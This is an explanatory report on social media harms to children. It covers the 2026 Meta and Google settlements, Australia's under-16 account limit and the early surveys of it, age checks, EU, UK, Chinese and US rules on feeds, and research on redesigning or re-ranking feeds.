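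The Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal also settled the claims of dozens of other states. News reports put the total between $16.7 billion and $18 billion, about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta agreed to set daily time limits and pauses for children, stop push notifications during school hours, strengthen age checks and parental controls, and limit features such as like counts. It also agreed to restrict material about eating disorders and self-harm, but none of the reported terms would stop it from ranking the remaining posts by predicted engagement. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the deal was too lenient.

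The school districts want compensation for what they spent helping students. Breathitt was the test case for more than 1,000 others, and its settlement may become a model for them. Boninger (2026), in *Taken for a Googley Ride*, advises other districts to refuse the terms Breathitt accepted from Google. She objects that the agreement entrenches Google's products in the district's schools and releases the company from responsibility for future harm to people there, even though the district had accused Google of harming students.

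### Why so few cases reach a verdict

Kaley's trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar cases are worth. More than 3,300 lawsuits are grouped together in the Los Angeles state court, according to Reuters' *What’s the latest in the trials* (2026). The companies would owe about $20 billion if every plaintiff won $6 million, and about $4 billion if only one in five did. One verdict does little to show which figure is closer, because even with a one-in-five win rate, plaintiffs would have a 20% chance of winning the first trial.

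More verdicts would narrow the range, but the companies keep settling. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have decent defences, especially on causation. It is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a specific person. He suggests they are settling even cases they might win because juries may have little patience with that argument and could award enormous damages. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner, thinks Snap settled to keep damaging documents from the public. Both could be right, and the terms of the individual settlements are confidential.

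If companies settle the cases they most expect to lose, the cases that reach a jury will make the rest look weaker than they are. A settlement also isn't an admission of liability and doesn't set a precedent. A California appeals court could set one by deciding whether an endless feed is a product design or a way of publishing other people's posts. If it published that decision, the trial judges handling the other Los Angeles cases would have to follow it.

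## Did Australia's under-16 limit work, and who has followed?

Lawsuits like Kaley's come years after the alleged harm. Australia has tried to prevent such harm by keeping children under 16 from having social media accounts. Its law, the first of its kind, took effect on 10 December 2025. Companies closed millions of accounts, but most under-16s kept using the same apps in the first few months. The law has therefore barely tested whether using social media less would make children healthier.

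### What the law requires

The law requires certain companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, thinks it covers ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. But eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) explains that the regulator has no formal power to decide which services count, so a court would have to settle any dispute.

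One of the conditions in eSafety's *Social media age restrictions* is that a service has a "recommender feature", a "logged in feature" or both. Online games and standalone messaging apps are exempt. When the law took effect, the services that the regulator considered outside it included Discord, Roblox, Messenger and YouTube Kids, according to eSafety's *How do the social media age restrictions affect me?*

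The limit applies to accounts, not viewing, so a 14-year-old can still watch public videos without logging in. The *Social media minimum age fact sheet* (2026) from Australia's Department of Infrastructure suggests that children are less likely to encounter "predatory algorithms" when they watch this way. That is plausible, because a recommender system learns less about someone if it can't connect today's viewing with last month's. It may still adapt to what they watch in one sitting.

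Courts can fine companies up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), but children and parents face no penalty. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government introduced a bill in June 2026 to double the maximum fine and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. By October the regulator had wider powers to gather evidence, but in November ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) still gave the maximum fine as A$49.5 million.

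### How platforms check ages

Age assurance means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. The law doesn't prescribe a method, but the regulator says that asking for a date of birth isn't enough and recommends layering several checks. A company can start with the data it already has. Meta, for example, uses AI to scan posts and captions for clues such as birthday parties or school grades, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a user seems underage, the company can ask for a selfie and use software to estimate their age. Users should be able to ask for a review if the software gets their age wrong.

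Companies can't force people to prove their age with government ID, and they don't have to check every Australian's age, according to eSafety's *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry*. Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages* reports that there is also no legally enforceable standard for how accurate age checks must be.

Accuracy matters most close to the limit. Suppose an app's age estimates follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and the app accepts anyone who appears to be 16 or older. It would accept about 37% of people aged fifteen and a half, but only 0.4% of 12-year-olds. If it accepted only people who appeared to be 18 or older, it would let in about 5% of those aged fifteen and a half, but it would also turn away 75% of 17-year-olds, who would then have to prove their age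 another way. These numbers are invented, but any method that estimates age involves the same trade-off.

### Did children stop using the apps?

Companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta alone had barred 1,536,000 by December 2026. These totals don't reliably show how many children stopped using the apps. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, many have several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another.

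Surveys are more informative. The regulator questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026.

| Children aged 10–15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
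| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the law still had one afterwards. Of all the children, 13% went from having an account to having none, but most of them kept watching without one. Only 3% of all the children went from having an account to not using the platforms at all. About three in five used social media at least daily in both surveys.

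The study has no comparison group. Social media use usually rises with age, and the children were a few months older in the second survey, so the law may have reduced use slightly more than the surveys measured. The regulator also enforces the law it was evaluating, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, a study in the *BMJ*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and about three months later. Their main analysis, a regression discontinuity design, compared participants just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be much alike except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would suggest that the law was working.

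The estimated difference in daily use at age 16 was 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The analysis included only the 87 participants who were close enough to their 16th birthday. Even if the law had halved daily use, the study could still have produced this result. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small.

Their simpler figures are more useful. At follow-up, 86% of the 12- and 13-year-olds and 89% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the past week. The table shows how the share using social media every day changed.

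| Age at follow-up | Any social media, every day | A restricted platform, every day |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51% → 49% | 60% → 52% |
| 14–15 | 78% → 69% | 77% → 65% |
| 16 and over | 80% → 89% | 89% → 85% |

Some figures in the second column are higher than those in the first, perhaps because some children don't think of YouTube as social media. Daily use of any social media fell by 9 points among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose by 9 among those too old for the limit, which suggests the law had an effect. But on the restricted platforms, where the effect should be clearest, daily use fell by 12 points in the younger group and 4 in the older one. Chance could explain that 8-point difference in a sample this small.

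A third study, in *JAMA Pediatrics*, surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 of them had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. They spent about as long on social media each day as a different group had in February 2024. More than two years separated the surveys, so an unrelated rise in use could have hidden a modest effect of the law. Still, this is some evidence that use hadn't fallen sharply seven months into the ban.

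### Why did so many keep their accounts?

Among the 357 children in the regulator's survey who still had accounts, the most common reason given was that a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). Other reasons were that the account listed an age of 16 or over (37.1%), that an age check had got their age wrong (18.2%), and that a parent had helped them (about 11%). Children could give more than one reason.

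Barnes and colleagues also found some evasion. Among under-16s who used the restricted platforms, 15–19% had used a fake account and 9–29% someone else's, depending on their age. Only 2–3% had disguised their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or similar tool. Evasion could become more common if the checks improve, because few children now need to evade them. When Britain introduced age checks for harmful content, subscriptions to some VPN services rose more than tenfold. But Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that visits to pornographic websites there fell by 30–50%, so checks can reduce use even when some people get around them.

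The government blames the companies. In October 2026, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the regulator was preparing a Federal Court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, though it hadn't yet filed one. Meta says it is complying and that platforms are applying the law inconsistently. It wants app stores or phone operating systems to check ages once and pass the result to every app. That would spare families repeated checks, but it would move much of the responsibility from Meta to companies such as Apple and Google. It wouldn't help much when a child borrows an older person's phone.

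### Does using social media less improve children's health?

The Australian studies so far provide little evidence on whether leaving social media improves children's well-being. In the regulator's survey, most children reported little or no change in their well-being, and 65.4% thought the limit hadn't affected them. This is weak evidence against a benefit from leaving, because so few children left. If 13% of children lost all their accounts and each gained 0.1 SD in well-being, more than adults gained by leaving Facebook in 2020, the average gain would be 0.013 SD, far too small for a survey of 803 children to detect.

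The better evidence for a health benefit still comes from studies of social media use. The Melbourne researchers designed theirs to test a hypothetical ban, according to Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters*. Girls aged 12 and 13 had a higher risk of mental health problems even at an hour of use a day. The estimates assume that social media use causes the extra risk and that a ban would reduce use. One of the researchers, Susan Sawyer, has suggested considering a lower age limit, according to EducationHQ's *Social media most harmful for younger adolescents*. A lower limit would target the ages with the strongest evidence of harm and let 14- and 15-year-olds keep in touch with their friends.

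The regulator plans to follow its full sample of 4,121 children, aged 10 to 16 at the start, for two years. It will combine surveys with interviews, phone-tracking data and official records, and will measure mental health as well as social media use. Because the law applies nationwide, researchers have no control group of Australian 13-year-olds who are exempt from it. They can compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how closely their parents supervise them.

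Barnes and colleagues think the full effects may take a decade to appear. They expect the law to help children who are now under 8 the most, because delaying a habit is probably easier than breaking one. An independent review of the law is due within two years of its start.

### The case for and against a limit

Supporters of a limit argue that it can free families from a collective trap, in which each child wants an account because everyone else has one. The regulator's survey offers some support for this. The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed (17.3%, down from 22.6%). If these shares keep falling, use may fall too, even without perfect age checks.

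The most serious objection is that some teenagers will lose support they can't easily replace. AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* (2026) reports that Australia's Human Rights Commission has warned that the limit could isolate young people from their peers. Messaging apps and some mental health forums remain open to under-16s, which should help those who already have friends or know where to look. They are less useful to a teenager who relies on a feed to find others with the same illness. So far, only a small proportion of the children in the regulator's survey have said they feel less connected or find it harder to communicate, but most had kept their accounts, so stricter enforcement could isolate more of them.

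Age checks also affect adults, because a company can't identify under-16s without judging everyone's age. A face scan or an AI search through old posts is intrusive even if nobody has to show ID. Reddit raised privacy in its challenge to the law. Australia's High Court heard that challenge in November 2026, together with a case from a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project. Both challengers also argue that the law restricts political communication. The government's lawyer called it a modest and justified restriction.

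A limit may also make children's use harder to supervise. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. A 13-year-old who claims to be an adult may lose the protections that apps give teenagers.

Finally, a limit could reduce the pressure on companies to make their feeds safer, because they can reply that children shouldn't be using them. Under-16s who watch without an account, and everyone who turns 16, will still see whatever the feeds show. But a government can regulate both access and design, and Australia is planning further rules on the risks of feeds. Barnes and colleagues think that changing teenagers' habits will probably take both kinds of measure.

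### Age limits elsewhere

Other governments began following Australia before it had any results. The table, drawn mostly from Barnes and colleagues, shows the steps several had taken by June 2026.

| Place | Proposed minimum age | Step taken | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | The government announced a ban in June 2026 | Announcement |
| France | 15 | The National Assembly passed a bill in January 2026 | Bill passed by one house |
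| Malaysia | 16 | The government said in November 2025 that it would introduce a ban in 2026 | Announcement |
| Slovenia | 15 | The government was preparing a bill in February 2026 | Draft |
| Poland | 15 | The ruling party was planning a ban in February 2026 | Party plan |
| European Union | 16 | The European Parliament called for a limit in November 2025 | Non-binding resolution |

None of these steps put a limit into force by itself, though some plans may have advanced since. Spain and Denmark were also considering limits, and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) lists Greece, Norway and Türkiye among the countries moving towards similar laws.

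The British plan broadly resembles Australia's but adds restrictions, while the French bill includes some provision for parental consent. Consent would give families more choice but also bring back some of the pressure on parents to allow whatever their children's friends are allowed.

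## Can feeds be made safer by law or by redesign?

Australia's age limit doesn't change what a feed shows, so a teenager who turns 16 gets the same ranking as everyone else. Other governments have written rules for the feed itself, though most are new and enforcement has been slow. Companies have added safety features, but few teenagers switch on the optional ones, and many of the rest are easy to dismiss. Better defaults and different ranking look more promising, although no published test shows that they improve teenagers' mental health.

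### Rules for the feed

| Rule | What platforms must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Assess and reduce risks from recommender systems; offer a feed without profiling (largest platforms) | In force; findings on design still preliminary |
| UK children's codes | Keep content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds; show them less violence and bullying | In force since July 2025 |
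| China's minor mode | Offer a mode with age-appropriate content, time limits and a night-time block | In force since 2024; families choose whether to use it |
| California's SB 976 | Get a parent's consent before giving a minor a personalised feed | An appeals court let the feed rule stand in September 2025 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Get a parent's consent for a personalised feed or for night-time notifications about it | Passed in 2024; starts 180 days after the state issues final rules, which it published in draft in September 2025 |

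The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess how their recommender systems might harm users and to take effective steps against those risks, but it doesn't ban any particular design. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the law, added guidelines on protecting minors. They recommend that platforms rely more on what children say they want than on what they linger over, and turn off autoplay for them by default. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform is complying.

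The European Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and reached its first preliminary finding on addictive design two years later. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. The Commission thinks the app's time limits are too easy to dismiss and its parental controls take too much time and skill to use. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

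The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok's owner hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta's apps in July 2026.

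In November, the European Commission made a further finding about the content of TikTok's feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which interacting with videos about sadness or body image brings more of the same. TikTok already has software that is supposed to prevent this by spreading out similar videos that are harmless individually. But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the company's risk report doesn't specify how much repetition is allowed. The report partly bases its claim of reduced risk on the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. That number doesn't measure whether the software works, because the software deals with videos that don't break the rules. A better test would measure how often a user who has watched one sad video is shown four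 more.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, blames the law's slow progress on letting companies write their own risk assessments, which regulators then have to prove inadequate without having set clear standards first. Dittmer wants binding design rules, which could come through two proposed EU laws, the Kids Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Fixed rules would be easier to enforce but could become outdated. For example, a ban on infinite scroll wouldn't stop a company from showing the same videos in batches of 20.

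Britain's codes are more specific about content, but University of Bristol researchers who interviewed teenagers about their feeds argue that the required risk assessments focus on individual posts. They want the regulator, Ofcom, to make companies assess the content that builds up over weeks, and to consider limits on repeated distressing content and a simple way to reset a feed.

China has the strictest time limits. Its 2024 guidelines for minor mode recommend a default of one hour a day for under-16s and two hours for 16- and 17-year-olds, with no use between 10 pm and 6 am. The audit of Douyin and Kwai found no harmful videos in this mode, but the mode protected few of the teenagers surveyed because most didn't use it.

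### American law and the First Amendment

The laws in California and New York define an "addictive feed" as one that chooses or orders posts using data about the user. They still allow a feed of accounts the user follows. Instagram would have to return to something like its 2015 feed for most minors, and TikTok would have to offer them a very different product.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the feed rule stand because NetChoice hadn't shown that personalised feeds in general are protected expression. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because that rule restricted the display of particular information. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own challenges that November. Britain and China have no equivalent of the First Amendment,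 so companies there have fewer grounds to ask a court to strike down such rules.

Less than a year after that ruling, Meta agreed in a settlement with 47 states to hide like counts from teenagers by default. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, argues that settlements let governments obtain changes they couldn't constitutionally require by law. The users affected, including children, get no chance to object. About $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on the states persuading its rivals to accept similar terms. A month later TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states follow. Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product weaker than Meta's.

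Meta's settlement terms include a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can change, and a block on access between midnight and 6 am (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). The night-time block is probably more useful, because few teenagers spend two hours a day on Instagram and a curfew was the easiest restriction to keep in the British government's study of families.

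Teenagers will also be able to choose a chronological feed, but they must switch to it themselves. Infinite scroll stays, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, but its recommendations are mostly non-binding, and the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers won't learn whether the changes worked.

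### Settings, limits and defaults

Since September 2024, Instagram has been moving under-18s to Teen Accounts, which are private by default, prompt users to leave after an hour and mute notifications overnight. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. A year later, Arturo Béjar, university researchers and several campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports that eight worked as advertised, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta called the report misleading. The testers were critics of the company, and their count weights minor and important tools equally. Many of the tools also deal with messages and comments, so the result is only partly about feeds.

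TikTok has given under-18s a default limit of an hour a day since 2023, but they can enter a passcode and carry on. The time-limit tool that TikTok tested cut teenagers' average use by only a minute and a half.

Whether Instagram users hide like counts depends heavily on the default setting. According to an internal document from 2021, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of users hid the counts when they had to choose to do so, while 35% left them hidden when Instagram hid them by default.

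In the same figures, 65% of people turned the like counts back on, though people usually leave default settings alone. Hiding the counts by default can therefore protect people who don't care either way, but it does less for those who care most about likes, who may be the ones the counts upset.

Hiding likes also did little for how people felt. In Instagram's test, it cut reports of negative comparison by only 2% and left general well-being unchanged. Béjar's survey implies that about 21% of 13- to 15-year-olds felt worse about themselves in a given week because of other people's posts. If hiding likes cut that share by the same 2%, it would help about four in every 1,000 teenagers that age.

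### Interrupting a long session

*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to interrupt people who had been scrolling for 15 minutes. Adults in the United States and Britain installed an app that detected long sessions on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. Each time, the app randomly chose a pop-up suggesting a break, vibrations that grew stronger, or dark spots that gradually covered the screen. The main analysis covers 104 people who experienced all three within a week.

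The median time to stop was 7 seconds after the pop-up, 28 seconds after the vibrations began and 56 seconds after the first spots. Part of this difference comes from the design, since 90% of the spots appeared in the last 30 seconds of a three-and-a-half-minute build-up. The type of interruption made little difference to people who weren't impulsive, but impulsive people rated the pop-up most effective. People who ignored the pop-up at first soon rated it much lower, while ratings of the spots held up for longer.

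Seven seconds seems impressive for a message much like the ones TikTok and Instagram already use, and is hard to reconcile with TikTok's minute and a half a day. One possible explanation is that people stop and then come back. In about 14% of cases, participants started another long session within five minutes, and the app didn't record shorter ones. Another is that the pop-up also reminded participants that they could get paid, since they earned about 50 pence for each questionnaire, which appeared only once they stopped scrolling. The study had no group without interruptions, so we can't tell how much scrolling any of the methods prevented.

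Changing what an app shows when it opens may make it easier for people to avoid a long session. In *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023), 46 American adults who wanted to change their YouTube habits used a substitute app for three weeks. One version opened on recommendations, another opened on a search box and hid recommendations by default, and a third let people switch between the two. The table gives medians, with ratings out of 7.

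| Version | Minutes in the week | Feeling of control | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations first | 117 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Search first | 145 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Switchable | 107 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

People spent more time on the search-first version than on the one with recommendations, and liked it better. They started fewer videos but watched each for longer. A regulator who judged the two versions only by time spent would have chosen the one people liked less. This fits what Lukoff and colleagues found when they asked 606 YouTube users what they wanted to change. About a third of their goals were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos.

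The switchable version always came last, so some of its advantage may come from people's growing familiarity with the app. The recommendations were also poorer than YouTube's own, because they consisted largely of videos popular across the United States. This makes the study weak evidence against personalised feeds. It may even point to a problem with unpersonalised feeds, since an app like TikTok might fill them with whatever is popular.

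### Changing what the ranking rewards

A company can keep a personalised feed and change what earns a video its place. One method, similar to YouTube's, is to predict how each user would answer a survey about a post and add the prediction to the ranking score:

Ranking score = engagement score + weight × predicted survey answer

One platform's predictions of how people would rate posts had a correlation of only 0.2 with their actual ratings, but even predictions this weak can help when a feed has hundreds of posts to choose from. If predictions and ratings both follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions average 1.75 standard deviations (SD) above the mean prediction. Their actual ratings would average 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 SD above the mean rating. The gain would be smaller in practice because the feed would still weigh engagement too.

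In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicting whether users would say in a survey that a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The wording of such surveys matters a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues report that people rarely rate a post below four out of five, so some surveys offer mostly positive options. Surveys may also fail to protect vulnerable teenagers, because a girl with an eating disorder may sincerely say that a dieting video was worth her time.

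Quality scores avoid this problem because they rate the post itself, whoever is watching. Platforms already use them against clickbait and spam. In Facebook's test, removing some of them raised activity at first but lowered it within two years, so quality scores can benefit a company in the long run as well as its users. But in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, says it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit in two years. The scores with the largest effect in Facebook's test also targeted only clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, so they would not catch a well-made video of a very thin dancer.

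For teenagers like that, the topic and the amount of repetition matter more. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares as a reason to promote political posts. A company could similarly ignore expected watch time when it ranks videos about dieting or sadness, and limit how many appear in a day. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender system that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it. Focusing on those users is better than trying to lower the average if a minority suffers most of the harm.

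A limit on harmful videos works only as well as the software that recognises them. Suppose a feed would show a teenager 18 harmful videos in a day, the software recognises two thirds of them, and the limit is four. She would still see ten: the four allowed and the six that the software missed. In Meta's own study of teenagers, its existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive material, so a limit based on those tools would have done almost nothing.

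Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, propose measuring how much a feed gives people to think about. A language model scores each video from 0, for pure entertainment or emotion, to 6, for a general principle that viewers could apply elsewhere. The score for a list of K videos is the total divided by the maximum possible:

List score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) ÷ 6K

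A list of five videos with depth scores of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 would get 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2. Deng and colleagues scored about 150,000 videos and found that the lists from 13 recommender systems were barely deeper than a random selection. If a random selection is about as shallow, most of the shallowness comes from what people upload, although Deng and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for shallow videos. The scoring model uses only captions, categories and speech, so it can't assess a silent demonstration. A high depth score also doesn't mean a video is safe, because a clear step-by-step guide to eating less would score 3.

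### Letting users steer

Jonathan Stray, another guest in Hendrix's interview, says that 1% or 2% of people use feed controls. Even a few clicks can be useful if the company learns from them. On Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones, but when the company trained its ranking on people's use of the "X" that removes a post, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts fell by 8–10%. The teenagers in the Bristol study, however, said that "not interested" had little effect and that upsetting videos came back over time. These findings are compatible because a click may improve the feed slightly for everyone without doing much for the person who clicked.

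Stray hoped that language models would let people tell TikTok to find them something happier. In December 2025, Instagram began letting American users see the topics behind their Reels and type in what they wanted more or less of. In the two-selves model, a written request lets the reflective self influence the feed beyond the next swipe. But people who rarely press a button may be even less likely to type a request. A teenager could also ask for more weight-loss videos, so a platform would still need limits that she can't remove.

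### What a safer feed might cost

A chronological feed is the easiest change to write into law, but it can remove useful filtering along with the personalisation. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts a day, and switching Facebook users to one raised the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by allowing companies to keep quality checks that don't depend on the user. They couldn't easily replace the personalised recommendations that help a teenager who follows nobody on TikTok find videos about chess.

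Limits on sad or food-related videos would also remove some that help. In the feeds of people with eating disorders, recovery videos and harmful ones tend to appear together, so software that cuts one kind will often cut the other. Search could reduce this loss, because people could still look up recovery stories.

Special rules for minors also require companies to work out who is a minor. From 2027, California's law applies unless a platform has reasonably determined that a user is an adult, which leads to the same intrusive checks and mistakes as an age limit. Safer defaults for everyone would avoid these problems, but adults would have to switch personalisation back on, and companies would lose some of the viewing time they sell to advertisers.
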